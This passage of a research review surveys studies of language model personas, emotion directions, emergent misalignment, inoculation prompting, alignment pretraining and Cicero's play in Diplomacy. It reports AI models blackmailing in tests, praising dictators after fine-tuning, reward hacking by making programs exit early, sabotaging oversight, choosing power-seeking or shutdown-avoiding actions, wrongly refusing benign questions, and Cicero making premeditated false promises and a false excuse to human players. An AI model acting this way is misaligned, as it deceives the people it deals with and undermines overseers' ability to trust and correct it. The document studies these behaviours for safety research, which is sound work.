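In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with other people's emotions and then looked for the same states behind the Assistant's conduct. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels that emotion. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the network's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across all the emotions.

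They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, like those used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about certain activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model chose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second.

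A direction taken from stories about imaginary people can change what the Assistant says it would prefer to do. Sofroniew and colleagues report that such directions also affect how often the model uses blackmail in tests.

However, these directions reflect whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, regardless of which character has it. One test message came from a user who had been out of work for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. Immediately before the Assistant's reply, the "desperate" direction was active, although it was the user who was desperate. The "loving" direction was also active, as it was for all twelve messages of this kind, which fits the Assistant's tendency to reply with sympathy. So a network that represents a raider's anger might use that state to write the raider's next threat or a reply that calms him down.

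Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that records the Assistant's own mood, though the network can recompute it from the conversation. They stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

### How firmly the Assistant stays in character

If harmful characters share states with the Assistant, step 4 depends on how easily those states can come to control the Assistant's replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost. For each role they combined five instructions with 240 questions, then averaged each model's internal activity over the replies that fitted the role.

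Next, they looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was very close to the professional end. They defined the *Assistant Axis* as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

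Part of this axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues added it to the activity of two base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and a religious purpose less often. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on states that the network already used to predict helpful people. These shared states are a reason to expect the Assistant to be helpful, if sharing states with villains is a reason to expect villainy from it.

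A written instruction could move the models far from their usual character. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions with no such instruction, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When an instruction first told a model to play someone likely to comply, such as a violent extremist, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. Steering the models back towards the Assistant reduced that rate considerably.

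Models also drifted from the Assistant persona without any such instruction. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models kept to the persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed painful emotions or pressed them about their own nature.

The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant's usual character, the more often the model went on to answer harmful questions. The correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so leaving that character does not always lead to harm. The character the model moves towards also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant along the axis, yet models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

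To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*. If h is the network's activity, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a minimum level, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points towards the Assistant. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the formula adds 2v, which brings it up to 5. If it is 7, the formula changes nothing. Applied to several layers of the network at once, this reduced harmful answers to the role-playing instructions by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability.

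For these three models, one paragraph of instructions can be enough to produce harmful conduct, which supports the words "easily made disposed" in step 4. The support is limited because someone still had to ask the harmful question. Describing sabotage in the voice of an extremist when a user requests it does not show that a model would propose sabotage unasked. All three models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may stay in character better.

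### Playing a part without believing it

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that states a character's beliefs also comes to represent them internally as true. They used historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted some claims that scientists have since rejected, for example that light travels through an invisible aether. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

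Instructions alone made Llama 3.3 70B answer every question about its identity in character. But neither instructions nor training on 300 conversations in the character's voice moved the character's false beliefs much towards the "true" end of the scale. Sturgeon and colleagues also had the model state a false belief and then told it that many experts disagreed. After this training, the model usually took the claim back, often while still talking like the character.

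Two other kinds of training had larger effects. One was a more thorough form of character training, which uses a written description of the character's outlook and the character's reflections on itself. The other produced emergent misalignment, for which Sturgeon and colleagues measured the change on claims such as denials of historical atrocities. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Change in probe score for false claims | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim later |
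|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The top row is evidence against step 3. A model can play a raider convincingly while its network continues to represent the raider's false beliefs as false. The other rows show that some training begins to remove this separation. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the network already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes what the network represents as true about the world. They checked that the amount of training alone didn't explain the difference.

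The probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the network treats it as true. The model's behaviour gives the probes some support, since the model stood by about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The study tested beliefs about facts, so it doesn't show whether a model playing a raider takes on the raider's aims.

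### How a model handles its own words

Pre-training doesn't reward a network for treating its own words differently from anyone else's, but an assistant has to continue from what it has just written. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a difference in how the model treats the two by measuring the entropy of its next-word probabilities, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability.

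For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, using natural logarithms. The higher figure is equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely words, while the lower one means the model was almost certain of the next word. Web pages might be harder to predict than chat, so G. and Lindsey also had five models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model on all five sets of answers. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. Llama's base model showed almost no such difference, and neither did the smallest post-trained models.

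G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format the same but replaced the Assistant's replies with another model's. The original model represented its uncertainty along almost perpendicular directions in the two cases, even when the amount of uncertainty was equal. So, at least for uncertainty, it uses largely different internal states for its own words and another model's. This result doesn't show whether the same is true of traits such as cruelty. Steering with these directions had little effect on how certain the model was, so they may be a by-product of something else.

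G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulating a character to *enacting* one, in which the model treats the character's words as its own actions. They also consider a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to have any idea of itself. Even a base model becomes more certain after a series of unsurprising words. Post-training usually adjusts only the Assistant's turns, which could make the Assistant's typical phrases especially unsurprising, strengthening this effect.

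On either explanation, the Assistant has a special place among the characters. Llama was most certain when, as the default Assistant, it read text it had also written as the default Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports another sign of this. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles as 22 different characters, then asked it, while it played each character, whether it had written each summary. As the Assistant, it answered yes for most of the librarian's summaries but hardly any of the pirate's. As the pirate, it answered yes for 97% of the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it did so for only 30% of the pirate's.

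For distinctive characters like these, the best guide to whether the model would claim a summary was the difference

H(Assistant) − H(character)

where each H is the entropy when the model reads that summary in the given role. If the model was much more certain as the pirate than as the Assistant, the pirate tended to claim the text. G. tried putting other characters in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best choices out of 23. This suggests that a model playing a pirate still uses the Assistant as a point of comparison, although the evidence consists of correlations in a single model.

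The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is an author of *The Persona Selection Model*, *The Assistant Axis*, *From Simulation to Enaction* and the study of emotions. Independent teams would need to repeat the measurements, especially those on Claude, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine.

### When preferences change predictions

The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the model is supposed to write as somebody else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user lets a coin toss decide the model's task. On heads, the model must calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of the tasks it most prefers. On tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The message stops just before the user reports the result, and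 the model has to continue it as the user.

The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions with different tasks, including some in which tails led to the preferred task. The post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually stayed close to 50%.

These are bad predictions. If the coin is fair and the user reports it honestly, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.01 give an average penalty of 2.37 per toss, compared with 0.69 for a forecaster that gives each side 0.5. The four-step argument goes from prediction to disposition, but in this test the model's disposition distorts its prediction. As with the headman who expected every ally to change sides for three cows, the error is evidence of the forecaster's own preference.

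Marks and colleagues think the result rules out the idea that a post-trained model is purely a predictor, but several of the views they describe can explain it. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has adopted the Assistant's preferences. On the author view, it has learned to write stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits spread to other characters, including the user.

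Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved similarly when Marks and colleagues gave it the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no sign that the list was part of a conversation. A pure predictor would have continued the list, but the model changed the subject every time. Training a model to avoid harm can therefore make it worse at predicting people who intend harm. This fits the SimBench finding that post-training made models worse at predicting groups with divided opinions. If the village council asked an assistant with a strong preference for peace how likely a raid was, its answer might be too low, and the base model might give a more accurate estimate. The coin toss was invented, so it can't show how large that error would be in a forecast of real events.

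## Experiments that turn knowledge of a behaviour into a tendency to do it

A post-trained language model can usually explain how a swindler works but will usually refuse to swindle anyone. Researchers can train such a model a little further and see whether its behaviour changes. If they start from the same model each time, differences in what the model knew beforehand can't explain the results. This makes these experiments the most direct test of step 4.

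### From insecure code to general hostility

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned models on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

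Betley's team had two comparison groups. One set of models learned from secure code, and the other learned from insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a computer security course. Neither became broadly hostile. The second comparison is more informative because the code was nearly the same as in the main experiment. Practice at writing flawed code can't have caused the hostility by itself, so the cause must have something to do with what the code implied about whoever was writing it.

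A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning. A malicious assistant writes flawed code on purpose half the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 5% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.05 = 10. After three such answers the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user has asked for flawed code to show a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation.

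*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study that found the toxic persona feature, showed that training on code was not essential to the effect. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't depend on breaking down a habit of refusing.

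The same team also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes referred to other characters, such as a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already contains a representation of it. This supports the description "easily made disposed", although the training data were artificial. When the researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but it didn't become broadly misaligned.

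### Whether the character was there beforehand

Nadaf tested whether the representation already existed in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the network's activity had to come from the description of the speaker. He repeated this for four unrelated topics, and the differences lay along similar directions in all of them. Their overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

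He then removed these directions from the network's activity throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise made 27.7% of its answers misaligned. The rate fell to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model could therefore already behave this way before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it do so.

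This evidence has some weaknesses. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method may block more than a bad character. Nadaf worked alone and used one fairly small model, which did not reproduce the difference between insecure and educational code that defines emergent misalignment. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The difference Betley's team found did appear in the first adjustment that training made to the network, where insecure code pushed it further towards misaligned answers than educational code did. But the gap was only about 7% of the push that both kinds of code produced, and ordinary chat pushed in the same direction slightly more than insecure code did.

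*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that training on insecure code damages a network's ability to keep its characters apart. If the training had only selected a villain, the trained model should resemble the original model playing one. But the original models' scores for care and fairness fell when they played a toxic character, whereas those scores stayed high in the models trained on insecure code. Both explanations could be true, since a network could favour a bad character and also become worse at separating characters. For step 4, selecting a villain would mean that the model has acquired the villain's tendencies, while damage would mean that it has partly lost the separation that kept a villain's lines out of the Assistant's replies.

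### Training on bad behaviour without acquiring it

If the spread of bad behaviour depends on what the training examples imply about the Assistant, a developer should be able to prevent it by giving the examples an innocent explanation. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then test the model without that instruction.

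In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English and still often used capitals. This may be because the instruction left training little to change. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the training penalty is 4.6, and training changes the network to reduce it. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the penalty is only 0.1. Tan and colleagues found that the probabilities of Spanish replies soon stopped rising during training when the instruction was present.

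To prevent emergent misalignment, researchers trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still wrote insecure code afterwards but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. An instruction that described the flaw in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned writing code without mentioning a flaw did not.

The method also worked on a dataset in which the assistant expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these harmless remarks had also made the model somewhat misaligned. Tan and colleagues think this happens because the model interprets the remarks as malicious. The model might instead learn only that the speaker isn't the usual Assistant, and shift towards other characters, some of whom are unpleasant.

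Inoculation seems to suppress the tendency towards broad misalignment more than it removes it. The inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and certain later instructions, including one only about code security, brought the broad misalignment back.

Tan and colleagues studied only training on written examples, but *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit early so that it appears to have passed its tests. The researchers first taught a model about such tricks through invented documents, which made up about 1% of its training text. This did not make the model misaligned, but it became broadly misaligned when it then learned to use the tricks. Adding a line to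 the instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable cut the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

So the model could know how to cheat without being misaligned, and could cheat nearly every time with much less of the wider misalignment. The researchers suggest that pre-training taught it to associate cheating with bad character, and that the added line broke this association. In the village, a system that learned to write false messages to the neighbours might become generally treacherous if the messages seemed to be its own idea, but much less so if the council had presented them as part of an agreed exercise.

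### Reading about what AI systems do

All the experiments described so far that changed a model's conduct gave it practice in the behaviour, through examples or rewards. Other researchers have trained models only on descriptions of a behaviour. Their experiments are closer to the four-step argument, because a description adds to what the model can predict without showing it how to act.

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat on its rewards but contained no examples of cheating. Models cheated more than the comparison models after training on documents that said Claude cheats, and less after training on documents that said it doesn't. The increase shrank after basic post-training but didn't disappear. The researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary,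 like results shared at a lab meeting.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four language models almost from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. One model read ordinary text. Another read text from which the team had removed most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The other two read ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

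The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which served goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They had written documents about the situations in the first set of questions, but not about those in the second. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
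|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A base model answers by predicting what an AI assistant would do, so it is unsurprising that documents about AI conduct changed its answers. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that was limited to the situations they covered, while the examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect that extended to other situations.

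Some of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, after the same post-training, the model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target a behaviour more easily when the model has learned a lot about it.

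Their models are far smaller than those in commercial use, and the cost of training meant they could train each version only once. The questions offered just two options and involved no real action. Along with the improvement, the models that read about well-behaved AI lost two to four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to AI agents. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a study from April 2026, summarises their results as suggesting that documents have a small effect compared with reinforcement learning, and that this effect doesn't extend far beyond the situations the documents describe. In most of their tests, documents about misaligned AI reportedly brought the same improvement as documents about aligned AI. If so,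 the documents may mainly have made it easier for later training to pick out the idea of good conduct, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the situations used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement persisted when users tried to undermine it.

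Documents can still influence the results of later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about the principles their developer wanted them to follow, then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their documents described different principles.

### A model that reads about its own mistakes

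The Qwen3-32B study examined most directly whether a model that knows how a character behaves will therefore behave that way itself. Qwen3-32B is a language model made by Alibaba, and its Assistant character is called Qwen3. The researchers compared two hypotheses. On the *predictor* hypothesis, the network predicts what Qwen3 would say and outputs it, including any mistakes it expects Qwen3 to make. On the *just-persona* hypothesis, the model uses everything it knows to pursue Qwen3's values, because nothing separate from the character is predicting it.

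Under the predictor hypothesis, an accurate prediction of Qwen3's behaviour would become Qwen3's behaviour, which is close to step 4 in its purest form. To test this, the researchers needed a case in which the network had correct information that its character lacked. They wrote about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, that described Qwen3 as holding a certain false belief. The documents made clear that the belief was false and never showed Qwen3 acting on it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with twice as many ordinary web pages.

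According to the documents in one version, Qwen3 believes that an enzyme works without a substance called lipoic acid, but the enzyme actually needs it. The researchers then asked the model eight questions about Qwen3's supposed error and eight about the enzyme itself. Some instructions told the model that it was Qwen3 or asked it to role-play Qwen3, one told it that it was Claude, and one condition had no instruction.

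The model reported under every instruction that Qwen3 makes this mistake. It was more likely to make the mistake itself when the instruction called it Qwen3, and most likely when it was role-playing Qwen3. In an example the researchers chose for its clarity, the model answered correctly as Claude, but as Qwen3 it denied that the enzyme needs lipoic acid and invented a chemical mechanism to explain why.

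The model adopted harmful errors much less than harmless ones. One set of documents described Qwen3 as believing that nickel carbonyl, a poisonous compound that can form at room temperature, forms only in the heat of industrial processes. Another set concerned the belief that eating laundry detergent capsules is safe, which the model almost never repeated except when role-playing. However, it also mostly did not adopt one harmless error, about haemoglobin.

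When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training on them, the model again reported that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not adopt it. This is hard to compare with training because a conversation could hold at most 30,000 tokens of documents, against about 20 million in training, and because it is unusual for a user to send a model many articles about the Assistant's errors. Documents about a tendency rather than a belief could change the model's behaviour even in a conversation, though training on them had a clearer effect. After training on documents saying that Qwen3 wrongly refuses questions about China, the model declined as Qwen3 to advise on gifts for a funeral in Beijing, but answered helpfully as Claude.

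In a further test, the researchers taught the model true facts about events in 2025 and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the network were predicting Qwen3, it should claim not to know the new facts. It refused to answer 5% of the time when told it was Qwen3 and 17% when told to role-play Qwen3, compared with 2% as Claude and 0% with no instruction. Before learning the facts, it refused between 36% and 56% of the time. Its refusals therefore depended far more on whether it knew the answer than on whether its character was supposed to know it.

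The researchers regard the study as largely a negative result. They had thought the model might adopt the false beliefs much more strongly. They conclude that it is mostly well described as being Qwen3, though some of its behaviour fits a predictor. The difference between harmless and harmful errors also suggests that whatever produces the answers has values of its own, or at least behaves as if it did.

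They also doubt that even the partial effect is evidence of prediction. "You are Qwen3" might work as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents, and the highest rates came from an explicit instruction to role-play. They propose training the model to think of itself as Qwen3 and then testing it without any instruction. A reader of the study suggested that the network does predict the character, but that post-training has added a filter against false or dangerous statements. Testing harmless preferences, such as a favourite colour, would help distinguish these explanations.

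Under any of these explanations, the study is evidence against the idea that knowing about a behaviour leads directly to doing it. The model had learned very thoroughly what Qwen3 would say, but often did not say it. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, a false belief took more than 3,000 training steps to reach the level it had reached by step 500 without such reasoning.

### How well models predict themselves

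If models carried out their predictions about themselves, those predictions should be accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked this in 12 models with nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on rewards and giving in when a user disputes a correct answer. They asked each model how often it would show each behaviour in various situations, then compared its estimates with what it did.

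The correlation averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general". Their answers therefore seem to come from a general theory of AI assistants. Models also gave lower figures for harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. Larger models predicted AI behaviour better, but were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

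Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour. It also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before fine-tuning. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that learning to predict a behaviour changes the tendency to perform it. But the model was learning about its own behaviour, and the result doesn't imply that training a model on records of other people's raids would make it more inclined to raid.

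### Whether knowing more makes the change easier

Giving a model the tendency to do something can take far less training than giving it the knowledge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already learned from a large part of the written record, and varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (about 1,500) were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code examples (about 4,500) were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, before the model's answers showed any problem.

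The change was just as easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each step, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5%. A tendency this easy to remove may be shallow, although Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to correct.

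Prior knowledge affects how a model generalises from a small amount of training. A network that had not learned that cheats are often dishonest in other ways would have no basis for generalising from cheating to other dishonesty. Tan and colleagues created an association of this kind by teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained the model on Spanish answers in capitals with the instruction "You are Bob". With that association in place, the instruction protected the model from picking up Spanish as a general habit about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. A second association, between a character called Alice and capital letters, worked less well.

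This gives the four-step argument some support, because a network that knows more about villains has more to generalise from when its training examples suggest that the Assistant is one. But the same knowledge can make good conduct easier to teach. In the invented documents that reduced misalignment most, the AI often considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model learned about both the option and the refusal. Tice and colleagues also cite research in which models became safer after post-training if their earlier training had included toxic text. This fits Sornette and colleagues' recommendation not to remove whole classes of ugly behaviour from training data.

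In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering out text about AI systems reduced misalignment, even though the filter left accounts of human violence in place. This suggests that what a model learns about how AI assistants behave affects how it behaves as one. It does not show that knowledge of violence makes a model violent. For a forecaster trained on village records, stories about forecasters that organise raids might be a greater risk than a complete history of the raids.

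A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about raiding, confirm that those trained on more of it forecast raids more accurately, and then count how many bad examples it took before each model began to plot. None of these studies did this. Tice and colleagues came closest. They tested whether training a model on text about well-behaved AI would protect it from emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

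## How AI systems behave in conflicts they can predict

Some AI systems choose their moves by forecasting what other players will do. When one of these systems betrays an ally, observers know that it could both predict a betrayal and commit one, but not whether the predicting contributed to the betrayal. A threat from a language model is also hard to interpret, because it looks the same whether the model is pursuing its own aim, playing a role researchers assigned, or estimating what people would do.

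### Predicting another player with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately joined prediction to action, an idea they took from simulation theory. Their agents play simple games on a grid, and each has a hidden goal. An agent infers the other player's goal by working out what its own goal would have been if it had made the same moves.

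Each agent is a single neural network that takes in the state of the game, its own goal and its current guess about the other player's goal. To predict the other player, it switches to that player's position and swaps the two goals. It then adjusts its guess until the network assigns a high probability to the move the other player just made. For example, suppose the network would step left 70% of the time if its goal was to collect orange coins, but only 10% of the time if its goal was to collect blue ones. If the other player steps left, orange becomes the better guess.

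In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each agent secretly has a colour of its own, and both receive the same reward:

R = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

If the two agents collect four coins of each agent's colour and none of the third, they score 16 + 16 = 32. If they collect four of one agent's colour, two of the other's and two of the third, they score only 16 + 4 − 4 = 16, so they do better if they discover each other's colour. Agents that used their own policy in this way learned to collect more of their partner's coins than coins of the third colour. Two rival designs predicted the partner's next move about half the time but never learned to tell the partner's coins from the third colour. In another game, agents competed for scarce ingredients, and those that modelled their opponent this way won about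 75–80% of games against the rival designs. Across three games, these agents identified the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

Something close to step 3 is true of these agents by design, since they predict another player's move by running the same network that chooses their own moves. But step 4 doesn't follow. The same method produced helpful partners in the coin game and competitors in the ingredients game, because the rewards were different. Also, when an agent predicts another player, it updates only its guess about that player's goal. Its network changes only in response to its own rewards, so it could repeatedly observe another player stealing without becoming more inclined to steal.

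The agent can predict a move only after it has learned to make that move itself. In a third game, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other goes through. An agent could interpret its partner's moves only after it had learned both roles. A village council that wanted to use this kind of agent to forecast raids would first have to train it to raid, and its forecasts would be less accurate wherever the raiders behaved differently from it.

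### One policy for forecasts and moves

Meta's AI system Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but each tries to win alone, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. In an online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average.

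In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues combined a language model with a planner to build Cicero. It infers the other players' intentions from their messages, plans its moves, and writes messages that fit the plan. Its forecasts of rivals' moves and its own moves both start from a policy trained to imitate recorded human games, which planning then adjusts.

Members of the same team had developed the planning method on games without conversation. It treats each player as someone who wants a high score but pays a cost for departing from human habits. If τ(a) is how often people take action a, V(a) is the score the action is expected to bring and λ sets the cost of departing from habit, the probability of the action is proportional to

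τ(a) × exp(V(a)/λ)

Suppose people in a certain position attack their ally 10% of the time, and the planner values an attack at 0.2 more than keeping the peace. The probability of an attack rises to 14% if λ is 0.5, and to 45% if λ is 0.1. The agent in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) assumes a high λ for the other players and uses a lower one itself, so with these numbers it would predict that an ally in that position attacks 14% of the time, but would itself attack 45% of the time. Both figures come from the same record of human betrayals and differ only in the weight given to winning.

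*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) compares agents of this kind with a pure imitator. With λ at 0.1, the planning agent predicted people's moves in Diplomacy about as accurately as the imitator but scored 1.4 times as high. Two agents can therefore predict people's moves about equally well and still play quite differently.

### Cicero's broken promises

Meta's developers tried to make Cicero honest by training it on a "truthful" subset of human conversations and training it to write messages that reflected the moves it expected to make. They also said it would never intentionally backstab its allies.

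Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, checked the published game records and found that Cicero had deceived other players. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this deception premeditated, because Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise. In another game, after a server failure took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

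In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) estimated how often Cicero deceived people, which these examples don't show. In 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, 20 of which Cicero won, they used software to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made. By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. The comparison is rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it missed vaguer deceptions such as a false offer of alliance. The human players nevertheless suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages, twice the rate for messages from other people.

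Removing lies from Cicero's training conversations didn't prevent betrayal, probably because the betrayals came from the planner. A message can describe the current plan truthfully and still become a broken promise when the planner finds a better move. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise traces the deception to the pursuit of goals through dialogue, in a game where revealing hostile plans puts a player at a disadvantage. It adds that Cicero's message filtering concealed such plans.

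Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that conversation contributed little to Cicero's success. When copies of Cicero played each other, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero acted to win, as its designers intended, and the rules of Diplomacy allow betrayal. Cicero is good evidence that a system can use one model of human conduct both to predict betrayals and to carry them out. It also suggests that how often the system betrays depends on its planner's objective.

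### Frightened characters in a virtual town

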